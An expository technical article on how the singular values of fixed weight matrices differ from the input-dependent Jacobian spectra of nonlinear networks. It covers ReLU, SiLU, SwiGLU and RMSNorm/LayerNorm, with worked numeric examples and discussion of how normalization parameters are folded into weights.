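# Input-dependent Jacobian spectra and static weight spectra in nonlinear neural networks

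## Weight matrices, Jacobians and their singular values

Most of the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network are in its weight matrices. Each weight matrix is a linear map that applies the same rule to every input vector. The singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks directions by how much the matrix amplifies them. Between the matrices, the network applies nonlinear functions, whose effect depends on the input. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes how the output responds to small changes around a particular input. Its singular values can change with the input, while those of the weight matrices stay fixed. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks use both the weights and the Jacobian, which can differ in the directions they identify as important.

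### A matrix as a list of gains

The matrix W with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) sends a vector (a, b) to (2a + 2b, −a + b). It stretches and turns most inputs by amounts that are hard to guess from its four entries. Its effect is easier to describe along two perpendicular input directions. W sends vectors along (1, 1) to the first axis, stretching them by a factor of 2.83, and vectors along (−1, 1) to the second axis, stretching them by a factor of 1.41. Every other input is a sum of vectors in these two directions, so these two facts describe W completely.

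The SVD finds such a description for any matrix. It writes

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the v's are perpendicular unit vectors on the input side (the right singular vectors), the u's are perpendicular unit vectors on the output side (the left singular vectors), and the σ's are the gains, or singular values, in descending order. Each term measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and sends the result out along uᵢ. The largest gain, σ₁, is the greatest stretch that any input can undergo. The singular values of a trained weight matrix, or of a fixed product of such matrices, make up its weight spectrum.

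### Where the matrices sit in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position (a token is a word or piece of a word) to which every layer adds its output. Each transformer block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, followed by an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. In the MLP layer, a matrix W_in maps the stream vector to a hidden layer of neurons, an activation function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix W_out maps the result back to the stream.

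Modern models also rescale the vector before each of these layers, by LayerNorm or by the simpler RMSNorm. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final stream vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. W_in, W_out and the unembedding matrix are fixed linear maps, so each has one SVD, but the activation function and the normalization are nonlinear and can't be described by a single SVD.

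### The Jacobian and the chain rule

For a function with several inputs and several outputs, the Jacobian has one row per output and one column per input, and each entry is a partial derivative. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) illustrates this with the pair of functions 3x²y and 2x + y⁸, whose Jacobian has rows (6xy, 3x²) and (2, 8y⁷). At the point (1, 1) these rows are (6, 3) and (2, 8). At (0, 1) they are (0, 0) and (2, 8), so to first order the first output does not respond to small changes in either input. The Jacobian and its singular values therefore depend on the input, whereas the Jacobian of a linear function Wx is W everywhere. The singular values at one input form the Jacobian spectrum there, and the leading right singular vector is the direction of small input change to which the output responds most strongly.

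The chain rule extends this to a whole network. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that, for a function f followed by a function g, the Jacobian of the composition at w is the Jacobian of g at f(w) times the Jacobian of f at w. If g is nonlinear, its Jacobian depends on f(w), and therefore on the input w.

Now take a plain network with three weight matrices and an activation function φ after each of the first two. The weight matrices are their own Jacobians. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so one neuron's output does not depend on another neuron's input, and, as Parr and Howard show, its Jacobian is diagonal. The diagonal entries are the slopes φ′ at the values the neurons take for the input x. Writing D₁(x) and D₂(x) for these diagonal matrices,

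J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁.

The three W's are the same for every input. Biases, the constants that many networks add before each activation function, add no factor to the product, but they shift the values at which the slopes are evaluated. For the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each slope is 0 or 1, so D₁ and D₂ zero out some neurons and leave the rest unchanged. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU network without biases as a family of linear maps that share one set of weights. Each map has its own pattern of gates, the 0 and 1 slopes, and the input determines which pattern applies.

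Suppose a ReLU follows the 2 by 2 matrix W from above. At the input (1, 2), W gives (6, 1). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU deletes nothing and the Jacobian is W itself, with (1, 1) as its leading input direction. At the input (−2, 1), W gives (−2, 3). ReLU deletes the first neuron, so the Jacobian has rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). The only singular direction with nonzero gain is then (−1, 1), which the SVD of W ranks last, and small steps along (1, 1), which it ranks first, have no effect on the output. This example is simpler than most real layers because the output directions of W line up with individual neurons. When they do not, deleting neurons produces singular vectors that are not in the SVD of W.

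In a transformer, each layer's output is added to the residual stream, so the layer's factor in the product gains an identity matrix. For residual networks with one weight matrix per layer, *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) writes the factor as DW plus a multiple of the identity. Normalization contributes a further factor that depends on the input. The product still interleaves fixed matrices with matrices that depend on the input.

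### The deep linear case

Without activation functions, every D is the identity and J = W₃W₂W₁ at every input. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, study such deep linear networks and note that one can always rewrite them as a shallow network. The product matrix alone maps inputs to outputs, so its singular values are also the Jacobian's, and an analyst can compute them without looking at any input.

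Nonlinear activation functions can make the Jacobian's singular values very uneven even when each weight matrix has equal singular values, as orthogonal matrices do. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) calculates Jacobian spectra for very wide networks with random weights, including orthogonal ones. In a linear network with suitably scaled orthogonal weights, all singular values of the Jacobian are 1 at any depth. With ReLU, the spectrum spreads out as layers are added. In deep networks it resembles that of a linear network with Gaussian random weights, where most values are close to zero and a long tail of large ones develops. The calculation covers only untrained networks, so it doesn't show how much the weight and Jacobian spectra differ after training.

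Even in a linear network, the SVD of one weight matrix is not the SVD of the product. If W is followed by a matrix that leaves the first axis unchanged and multiplies the second by 10, the gain along (1, 1) stays at 2.83 but the gain along (−1, 1) rises to 14.1, so their ranking reverses. The two directions remain singular vectors only because the output directions of W coincide with the input directions of the next matrix. Saxe and colleagues identify this alignment as the condition under which a signal passes from layer to layer without mixing into other modes, and they impose it on the initial weights to make their equations solvable. When the alignment fails, the singular vectors change too. If the second matrix instead has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the leading input direction of the product is roughly (0.37, 0.93), which is not a singular vector of W.

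In a linear network, the function does not fully determine the singular values of the individual weight matrices. Ferrando and colleagues point out that one can rotate the hidden representation and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output. The same holds for any invertible transformation, and this can change the singular values of both weight matrices. The spectrum of one matrix so depends partly on how training happened to split the function between them. An activation function that acts neuron by neuron removes most of this freedom. The nonlinearity that makes the Jacobian depend on the input therefore also makes the individual matrices better defined, which is a reason to interpret them.

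A long product of matrices can be split into a later part A and an earlier part B. Haas and colleagues prove that when the leading singular values of A are very widely spaced, and B meets a mild independence condition, the leading output directions of AB approach those of A. This is because A squeezes a sphere into a long thin ellipsoid, and moderate distortions from B barely change its orientation. They also compared the output directions of a whole random product without gates with those of its later half, using a correlation that approaches 1 as the two sets line up in order. The correlation was 0.26 for two layers, 0.49 for ten and 0.84 for twenty. In a deep network, a long stretch of late layers can therefore approximate the output directions of the whole product, but a single matrix generally cannot.

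### Three reasons a weight spectrum can mislead

Inputs extend further in some directions than in others. A singular value measures the gain on a unit step in its direction, but the layer may never receive a step that large in that direction. In the 2 by 2 example, if typical inputs extend ten times further along (−1, 1) than along (1, 1), then (−1, 1) contributes five times as much to the output despite its smaller singular value.

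Model compression gives direct evidence of this, because compression methods delete the SVD terms with the smallest singular values, and researchers measure how much worse the model performs. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, keeping the top k terms gives the rank-k matrix closest to W. But Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, stress that this matrix doesn't necessarily best preserve the outputs W produces on real data. *SVD-LLM* (2024) therefore multiplies W by a matrix built from sample inputs before applying the SVD, so that each singular value measures the output error from deleting its term. On the language model LLaMA-7B, this method beat the plain SVD on three language-modelling datasets at every compression ratio tested, from 20% to 60%.

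*Dobi-SVD* (2025) makes a related comparison in five layers of a language model. At every layer and every k sampled, truncating the layer's outputs to k components reduced performance less than truncating its weights to k components. Part of this advantage is guaranteed, since the truncated output is by construction the best rank-k fit to the layer's output on the test data. That fit does not guarantee better performance from the whole model, so the performance result is still informative.

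Which components matter also depends partly on the text. Zhu and colleagues estimated the importance of each component in one attention matrix of LLaMA-7B. The top-ranked components mattered for both encyclopedia text and mathematics problems, but the importance of the lower-ranked ones depended heavily on the dataset. The importance score relies on gradients, which pass through the rest of the network, so it does not isolate the effect of uneven inputs.

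A layer's output goes into the residual stream, where later layers and finally the unembedding matrix act on it. A direction with a large gain in W_out may affect the token scores less than one with a small gain if the later matrices shrink the first and amplify the second. This is the same reversed ranking as in the deep linear case, so it can occur even without activation functions.

Nonlinearities change the map itself. When D(x) changes with the input, no fixed matrix equals the Jacobian at every input. By contrast, one can correct for uneven inputs by weighting the matrix with input statistics, and for other linear layers by multiplying the matrices together. Both corrections yield another fixed matrix with one SVD.

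In trained models, what an analyst should compute depends on how far the directions that matter at a given input differ from the leading singular vectors of the weights. One option is to analyse the weights alone, on the view that their leading directions still show what a layer can do. Another is to compute the Jacobian at each input of interest and take its SVD. A third is to average over many inputs and analyse what remains stable. A fourth is to analyse the fixed weight matrices together with the gating rule by which each input selects among their parts.

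## How activation functions and gates change a layer's linear map

A plain MLP layer computes f(x) = W_out φ(W_in x). Its Jacobian has the same form as the network product above, with the slopes at the neurons' pre-activations h = W_in x on the diagonal:

J(x) = W_out diag(φ′(W_in x)) W_in.

Written out neuron by neuron, the product is a sum:

J(x) = φ′(h₁)a₁b₁ᵀ + φ′(h₂)a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Here bᵢ is the i-th row of W_in, written as a column, and aᵢ is the i-th column of W_out. Each neuron has a fixed input direction bᵢ and a fixed output direction aᵢ, and its slope at the input x scales that pair's contribution to J. Unlike the singular vectors in an SVD, the neurons' directions are generally not perpendicular to one another, so changing the slopes usually changes J's singular vectors as well as its singular values.

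### Hard and graded selection

With ReLU, J(x) is the sum of aᵢbᵢᵀ over the active neurons, those with a positive pre-activation, so its rank is at most the number of active neurons. (ReLU has no derivative at zero, but almost no input gives a pre-activation of exactly zero.) If the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, at least a quarter of the neurons must be active for J(x) to have full rank. J(x) stays constant until some pre-activation crosses zero, so it also gives the exact change in the layer's output for any finite step that switches no neuron on or off.

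Many language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU and GELU. *The Credibility Transformer* (2024) defines SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both resemble ReLU far from zero, but their slopes change gradually in between. SiLU's slope is 0.5 at z = 0, peaks at about 1.10 near z = 2.4, and then approaches 1. It reaches a minimum of about −0.10 near z = −2.4 and approaches 0 as z decreases further. GELU's slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. So a neuron can contribute its rank-one matrix multiplied by 0.5, by slightly more than 1, or by a small negative number. The rank argument no longer gives a useful bound, because hardly any slope is exactly zero, although J may still be close to a matrix of low rank.

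### A change of ranking

Let W_in be diag(3, 1), let W_out be the identity, and let φ be ReLU. The singular values of W_in are its gains, 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

At x = (1, 2), both neurons are active and the Jacobian is J = diag(3, 1), so the first axis has the larger singular value, as it does in the weight matrix. At x = (−1, 2), the pre-activations are (−3, 2), so ReLU switches the first neuron off and J becomes diag(0, 1). The second axis now has the larger singular value, the same reversal as in the earlier 2 by 2 example.

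SiLU gives a similar result, but the change is gradual. At (1, 2) the Jacobian is roughly diag(3.26, 1.09), so its largest gain exceeds that of the weights. At (−1, 2) it is roughly diag(−0.26, 1.09). With the second coordinate held at 2, the second axis has the larger gain once the first coordinate falls below about −0.09. Near that point, the two gains are almost equal, so the SVD of J hardly distinguishes the axes.

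When the singular directions do not line up with individual neurons, the singular vectors change too. Suppose W_in has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its leading direction is (1, 1), with gain 3. If ReLU switches the second neuron off, the leading direction of J becomes (2, 1), with gain 2.24. If it switches the first neuron off instead, the leading direction becomes (1, 2). Both new directions are 18 degrees from (1, 1).

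The ranking of directions in W_in can also change without changing the layer's function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's row in W_in by a positive number and dividing its column in W_out by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged. Rescaling this way can turn W_in = diag(3, 1) and W_out = I into W_in = diag(1, 3) and W_out = diag(3, 1/3). The layer's output and Jacobian stay the same at every input, but the second axis now has the larger singular value in W_in. The product W_out W_in is still diag(3, 1), which is a reason to prefer it to either factor when describing a ReLU layer with a fixed matrix.

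### A layer whose weight product is zero

The product of a layer's weight matrices, W_out W_in, can differ from the layer's Jacobian. Suppose the input is a single number x, W_in is the column (1, −1), and W_out is the row (1, 1). One ReLU neuron receives x and the other receives −x, so the layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The derivative is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, but W_out W_in is 0.

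The product W_out W_in is 1 − 1 = 0, so its only singular value is zero. But the Jacobian is +1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x, because the two neurons, which would cancel if both were active, are never active together. An analyst who looked only at the product's spectrum would wrongly conclude that the layer does nothing.

In a ReLU layer without biases, changing x to −x switches every active neuron off and every inactive neuron on, so J(x) + J(−x) = W_out W_in. The fixed product therefore determines the sum of the two Jacobians but not either one individually. For |x|, the Jacobians are +1 and −1, so the product is 0 even though neither Jacobian is.

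The Jacobian spectrum also does not show the change of sign here. The singular value of J is 1 on both sides of zero, since singular values are never negative. The sign change appears only in how the input direction is paired with the output direction, so someone comparing layers across inputs has to keep the singular vectors along with the values.

### Ceilings on the gain

Weight spectra do limit what the Jacobian can be. ReLU slopes never exceed 1, so the diagonal matrix never lengthens a vector. If σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of W, then at every input

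σ₁(J(x)) ≤ σ₁(W_out) σ₁(W_in).

For SiLU, the right-hand side must be multiplied by 1.10, and for GELU by 1.13. Similarly, the k-th singular value of J is at most σ₁(W_out) times the k-th singular value of W_in, and so is the gain of J along the k-th right singular vector of W_in. A direction that W_in nearly erases therefore stays weak at every input. These bounds are especially useful for reading the weights when the spectrum of W_in falls off steeply.

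These are only upper limits. ReLU can switch off every neuron and make J = 0, so the weight spectra give no positive lower limit. They also don't determine which direction has the largest gain. In the diagonal example, the upper limits are 3 and 1, but the second axis has the larger gain at (−1, 2) because ReLU reduces the first axis's gain to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.

The same argument extends to deeper networks by multiplying the largest singular values of all the weight matrices. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) studies this product as an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For the networks considered here, that constant equals the largest Jacobian gain at any input. The paper observes that the bound is exact only if, at each activation layer, the slopes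 map the leading output direction of one weight matrix onto the leading input direction of the next. The slopes form a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, which limits how closely they can align these directions.

Scaman and Virmaux quantify the limit for the case where each matrix has one dominant singular value. The bound then depends on the overlap between the leading output direction u of one matrix and the leading input direction v of the next, maximized over the activation slopes. If u and v are random and the layer is wide, this overlap approaches 1/π, or about 0.32, so each activation layer cuts the bound roughly threefold. With five weight matrices and four activation layers, the reduction is about a hundredfold. They present this as the best improvement one can hope for, since real spectra may have no dominant value. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026)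 adds that singular vectors in real networks are not independent from layer to layer.

The 1/π result also explains how gates can create a strong response. Two random directions in a wide layer are almost perpendicular, so with every neuron active, the leading output direction u of one matrix would barely overlap with the leading input direction v of the next. The best slopes keep only the neurons where u and v have the same sign, which raises the overlap from nearly 0 to 0.32. The absolute-value layer is a two-neuron example. Its u and v have overlap 0 with both neurons active and 1/2 with one active. Both matrices have the singular value √2, so the gain with one neuron active is √2 · √2 · 1/2 = 1, which equals the size of the Jacobian, while the plain product bound gives 2.

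Even the refined figure is an upper bound, because there may be no input that produces the slopes that maximize it. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for a ReLU network with only two weight matrices, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The weights determine the constant, but their singular values alone are not enough to calculate it.

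### ReLU singular values

Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*, tried to define singular values for the nonlinear layer itself. Their starting point is that the ordinary singular values of a matrix A measure how well matrices of lower rank can replace it. Numbering from zero, as they do, σ_k(A) is the smallest worst-case error over unit inputs when a matrix of rank k or less stands in for A. They apply the same idea after the ReLU:

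s_k = min over L of rank ≤ k, max over ‖x‖ ≤ 1, of ‖ReLU(Ax) − ReLU(Lx)‖.

They prove that s_k ≤ σ_k(A) for every k. The proof needs only that ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so a low-rank replacement for A has no more error after the ReLU than before it. The inequality can be strict, as in the hidden layer of the absolute-value example, where A is the column (1, −1) and σ₀ is √2, but s₀ is 1 because at most one neuron is active at a time.

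Exact values of s_k seem intractable in general, so Dittmer and colleagues estimated upper bounds by fitting a low-rank layer with gradient descent. For random 4 by 4 matrices, these estimates were well below the ordinary singular values, particularly the largest ones. They then allowed for biases and replaced the unit ball with real data, using two small trained classifiers with three hidden layers each. In most of their tests, the largest estimate for a layer was higher on correctly classified inputs than on misclassified ones. They suggested that misclassified inputs overlap too little with the strong singular directions that ReLU does not block, but they did not test this hypothesis directly, and their evidence comes only from small networks.

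A pruning experiment supports the idea that ReLU layers can work at low rank. Dittmer and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest singular value from whichever layer was least affected, and retrained the network when its accuracy dropped or after every tenth step. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons started at about 52% accuracy and was still at roughly 50% when the ranks of its weight matrices had fallen to 18, 8 and 6. Retraining could have changed the remaining singular directions, so the experiment does not show that the original network computed mainly with the leading singular directions of its weights.

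More basically, ReLU singular values do not identify which directions matter. They describe the worst case over a whole set of inputs, with one matrix L for all of them, and they have no accompanying singular vectors. Dittmer and colleagues note that they found no straightforward way to extend the SVD itself. For a single input, they give the formula ReLU(Ax) = D_x UΣVᵀx, where UΣVᵀ is the SVD of A and D_x is the diagonal matrix of zeros and ones for that input. The output depends on how far x lies along each right singular vector and on how much of the resulting signal D_x removes.

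*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites this paper as demonstrating that only activations aligned with the largest singular values persist past ReLU, and uses this claim in arguing for interpreting image classifiers through the leading singular vectors of their weights. The inequality s_k ≤ σ_k does not imply the claim, and the diagonal example contradicts it as a general rule. At (−1, 2), W_in produces (−3, 2), and ReLU removes the component along the leading singular vector and keeps the other. The claim might still hold on average in trained networks, where the weights and inputs are not arbitrary, but testing that would require measurements.

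### Equal weight singular values and an uneven Jacobian

ReLU spreads out the Jacobian spectrum of a wide random network even when the singular values of each weight matrix are all equal. Pennington and colleagues use the term dynamical isometry for a Jacobian whose singular values are all close to 1. A network with this property does not stretch or shrink small changes to its input much.

Suppose a ReLU layer's weight matrix W is orthogonal up to a scale factor, with all its singular values equal to √2. In a wide random network, about half of the pre-activations are negative, so ReLU zeroes about half the rows of W in the layer's Jacobian. The Jacobian's squared singular values are then 0 for half the directions and 2 for the other half. Their mean is 1, so the layer preserves the squared length of a small random change on average, but their variance is also 1. Only the scale √2 keeps this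 mean at 1 through many layers. The typical gain shrinks exponentially with depth if the scale is smaller and grows exponentially if it is larger.

In *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018) derive a formula for the variance of the squared singular values of an L-layer network's Jacobian, in which the gates and the weights contribute separately. When the mean squared singular value is 1, ReLU gates add L to the variance, as much as Gaussian random weights do. Linear networks have no gate contribution, and orthogonal weights add nothing. The variance is therefore 0 for a linear orthogonal network, L for a ReLU orthogonal or linear Gaussian network, and 2L for a ReLU Gaussian network.

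The Jacobian's largest singular value also grows with depth. Pennington and colleagues calculated in 2017 that its square is approximately eL − e/2 for a deep ReLU network with L layers and orthogonal weights, where e is about 2.718. At 100 layers, the largest singular value is about 16, even though each weight matrix scales all directions equally and the mean squared singular value is 1.

The loss of isometry is specific to how ReLU treats small inputs. Scaling down the pre-activations doesn't help, because half of them are still negative and have slope 0. Hard tanh has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 outside, so if the pre-activations are small, nearly every neuron has slope 1 and the network is almost linear. The 2018 analysis finds that SiLU and a ReLU shifted so that its kink lies away from zero can also stay close to isometry with orthogonal weights. These networks have even spectra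 because their gates barely vary, which also removes most of their nonlinearity at initialization.

Pennington and colleagues' practical goal was faster training. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 200-layer networks, they found that the tanh networks closest to isometry learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. They also tracked the Jacobian spectra of tanh networks during training and found that isometry present at the start persisted for some time.

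The derivation assumes that the gates are random relative to the weights, but training changes the weights and the inputs that set the gates together. The derivation also gives only the distribution of singular values, not the directions a trained network would amplify at a particular input.

### SwiGLU and the response of the gate

In a plain MLP layer, the same pre-activation carries the signal and sets the slope. Gated linear units use separate matrices for the two jobs. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), Dauphin and colleagues introduced them in 2017 and Shazeer proposed several variants for transformers in 2020, of which SwiGLU became a standard component of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A SwiGLU layer computes

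f(x) = W_down (SiLU(g) ⊙ u), with g = W_gate x and u = W_up x,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Neuron i has the value SiLU(gᵢ)·uᵢ. A small change in x alters both factors, and the product rule gives one term for each. Collecting the terms for all neurons yields the Jacobian, which Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write in the same form:

J(x) = W_down [diag(SiLU(g)) W_up + diag(u ⊙ SiLU′(g)) W_gate].

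The W_up term describes how the output changes through the signal, with the gates held at their current values. This term alone is the layer's detached Jacobian, and multiplying it by x gives the layer's output. The W_gate term describes how the output changes through the gates, with the signal held fixed. A neuron contributes strongly to this term when its signal uᵢ is large and its gate is on a steep part of the SiLU curve. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same two terms by expanding a gated layer to first order, and calls them the un-gated path and the gated path.

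SwiGLU gives the input more influence over directions than the plain layer does, where each neuron keeps one input direction and only its strength varies. In SwiGLU, neuron i contributes its column of W_down times the input direction SiLU(gᵢ)·(row i of W_up) + uᵢSiLU′(gᵢ)·(row i of W_gate), which rotates as x changes.

The rotation can be large even in a single neuron. Let u = x₁, g = x₂ and W_down = 1, so the output is x₁·SiLU(x₂) and the Jacobian is the row (SiLU(x₂), x₁SiLU′(x₂)). At x = (1, 3) the Jacobian is about (2.86, 1.09), which lies 21 degrees from the first axis. At (10, 3) it is about (2.86, 10.9), which lies 75 degrees from that axis. The gate has the same value at both inputs, so gate values alone would not reveal the change. At (10, 0) the gate and the output are both zero, but the Jacobian is (0, 5), so the output still responds strongly to small changes in x₂.

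One can roughly estimate a layer's average gain from its weights and how active its gates are. Jaca and colleagues approximate the mean squared singular value of J from the overall sizes of the three weight matrices and the average squares of the entries in the two diagonal matrices. In a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the approximation follows the measured values across layers, with its main errors in the second and third. It neglects correlations between the rows of the weight matrices, and because it estimates only the average gain, it does not identify the leading directions.

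### Why SwiGLU has no fixed ceiling

For plain layers, J is bounded because the activation's slope never exceeds a constant. Neither diagonal matrix in the SwiGLU Jacobian is bounded, since SiLU(g) grows with g and u ⊙ SiLU′(g) grows with u. In the single-neuron example, the Jacobian at (t, t) is close to (t, t) for large t, so doubling the input roughly doubles the gain. Without SiLU, the layer would multiply g and u directly, making it bilinear, and its Jacobian would grow exactly in proportion to the input.

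Bounds therefore have to include the input. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) uses W_up x and W_gate x, as well as the norms of the weights, to bound how strongly a gated layer magnifies relative errors. *Hista and Numca* (2026) similarly states in a stability proof that the Jacobian of the SwiGLU nonlinearity has unbounded norm over the whole space but bounded norm on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

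A direct estimate shows how the weights and the input combine. The size of SiLU(gᵢ) is at most |gᵢ|, which is at most the length of row i of W_gate times the length of x. The slope of SiLU is at most 1.10. Writing ρ(W) for the length of the longest row of W,

σ₁(J(x)) ≤ ‖x‖ σ₁(W_down) [ρ(W_gate) σ₁(W_up) + 1.10 ρ(W_up) σ₁(W_gate)].

The row lengths matter because a gate multiplies each neuron separately, and a neuron with a very long row can have a much larger gate value than the rest. Two matrices can have the same singular values but different longest rows, so even this bound can't be computed from the weight spectrum alone.

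Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, arrives at a similar combination in seeking conditions for a network that applies one block repeatedly to converge. For SwiGLU, the conditions limit the row lengths and largest singular values of W_gate and W_up, but only the largest singular value of the output matrix. They also require the layer's input to be normalized. *Spike No More* (2023) derives a bound for SwiGLU layers with random weights that likewise relies on the layer normalization before a transformer's MLP layer. Normalization fixes the scale of x, which makes the estimate above a constant, but it also divides by an input-dependent quantity, which adds another nonlinear step to the map.

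## How normalization changes the map, and what folding it into the weights fixes

A transformer applies normalization before its attention and MLP layers and again before the unembedding matrix. If a layer f follows a normalization N, the combined map is f(N(x)), and its Jacobian includes a factor from N. Normalization layers also have learned parameters that rescale and sometimes shift each coordinate. An analyst can fold these parameters into the neighbouring weight matrices before computing an SVD, but cannot fold in the division by a scale, because that scale depends on the input and the matrices are fixed.

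### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Before its learned gain, RMSNorm divides a vector x with d coordinates by its root mean square r, so y = x/r and r² = (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d. A small change in x affects both the numerator and r. The derivative of r with respect to x is y/d, and the quotient rule then gives

J(x) = (1/r)(I − yyᵀ/d).

Jaca and colleagues derive the same matrix and describe it as a scaled projection. Since y has squared length d, yyᵀ/d is the projection onto the direction of x, and subtracting it from the identity removes that direction. One singular value is therefore 0, with x as its singular vector, and the other d − 1 all equal 1/r. The input sets both the common scale 1/r and the direction that disappears. (Real implementations add a small constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the gain along x tiny instead of exactly zero.)

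At x = (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5, or about 3.54, and y is about (0.85, 1.13). The Jacobian has rows of roughly (0.181, −0.136) and (−0.136, 0.102). Its singular values are about 0.283 in the direction (4, −3) and 0 in the direction (3, 4). The second is 0 because a step along (3, 4) only lengthens x, and RMSNorm undoes the lengthening. At x = (30, 40), y and the singular vectors are the same, but the larger singular value falls to about 0.0283.

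The same scaling holds for a whole layer f behind a normalization N. Because N(10x) equals N(x), f receives the same vector and its gates take the same values, so the Jacobian of f(N(x)) at 10x is one-tenth of the Jacobian at x. Doubling the input to a SwiGLU layer behind RMSNorm therefore halves its gain, whereas without normalization the gain can grow.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and then divides by their standard deviation s. The subtraction multiplies x by I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the all-ones vector. The normalized vector y has mean zero, so it is perpendicular to 1, and the Jacobian simplifies to

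J(x) = (1/s)(I − 11ᵀ/d − yyᵀ/d).

LayerNorm has zero gain along both the all-ones direction and y. The all-ones direction is the same for every input, but y varies. At x = (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3 and s is about 2.16, so a small step changes the output only if it has a component along (4, −5, 1), where the gain is 1/s, or about 0.46. With only two coordinates, the output is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) whenever the coordinates differ, so the Jacobian is zero.

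### What the scale and the missing direction do to a spectrum

When a weight matrix W is applied to the output of RMSNorm, the Jacobian from the stream to the output of W is (1/r)W(I − yyᵀ/d). The factor 1/r multiplies every singular value equally, so it cannot change their order at a given input. The factor I − yyᵀ/d removes one direction, which usually has a limited effect. The k-th singular value of W(I − yyᵀ/d) lies between the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values of W, so in a model with hundreds of dimensions most of the spectrum stays close to that of W.

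The exception is an input that points along a strong direction of W. With W = diag(2, 4) and x = (0, 1), RMSNorm turns x into (0, 1.41) and W produces (0, 5.66), so the entire output comes through the second axis, which has W's larger singular value. The Jacobian is diag(2.83, 0), which has no gain on that axis. Both descriptions are correct, because the second axis carries the signal but lengthening the signal slightly doesn't change the output. The Jacobian of a normalized layer can therefore mislead an analyst who wants to know what produced an output. The detached Jacobian, which holds r fixed, keeps the gain on that axis.

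The scale matters more once the residual connection is included. A block's Jacobian is the identity plus the layer's own Jacobian, and only the second part contains 1/r. Ignoring the missing direction, if the layer contributes diag(−1, 0.2)/r, then at r = 1 the sum is diag(0, 1.2), and the second axis has the larger gain. At r = 0.25 the sum is diag(−3, 1.8), and the first axis has the larger gain. So changing only the length of the stream vector can change which directions a block amplifies most. The identity also restores the direction that normalization removed. As Jaca and colleagues point out, a perturbation along x cannot pass through the normalized layer but continues along the stream.

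The normalization scale differs considerably even within one text. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the length of stream vectors in versions of the language model GPT-2 Medium. Vectors at the first token position were typically close to ten times as long as those at other positions. Normalization therefore multiplies a layer's Jacobian at the first position by a factor roughly ten times smaller, although the weights are the same.

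### Folding, step by step

LayerNorm multiplies y entry by entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β. The next matrix W then applies its own weights and bias b:

W(γ ⊙ y + β) + b = (W diag(γ))y + (Wβ + b).

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure, which starts from this identity. The analyst adds Wβ to the next layer's bias, then multiplies each column of W by the matching entry of γ. If several matrices multiply the same normalized vector, as W_gate and W_up do in a SwiGLU layer, the analyst applies γ to each of them.

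Leaving γ out of the weight matrix can reverse the ranking of its singular directions. Let W = diag(2, 1) and γ = (1, 4). The SVD of W alone ranks the first axis highest, with gain 2 against 1. But the matrix that acts on y is diag(2, 4), which amplifies the second axis most. The split between γ and W is also arbitrary, because multiplying an entry of γ by 4 and dividing the matching column of W by 4 leaves the network's function unchanged. Training can settle on either version, and only the folded matrix has the same spectrum in both.

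The third step is to subtract each row's average from the folded matrix. This does not change the output, because y has mean zero, but it can change the SVD a great deal. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 3, 3) and (1, −1, 0) has a leading singular value of 5.20, along the all-ones direction, and a second of 1.41. The first row always produces zero after LayerNorm, and centring removes it, leaving (1, −1, 0) as the leading direction. γ has to be folded in before centring because γ ⊙ y, unlike y, generally does not have mean zero.

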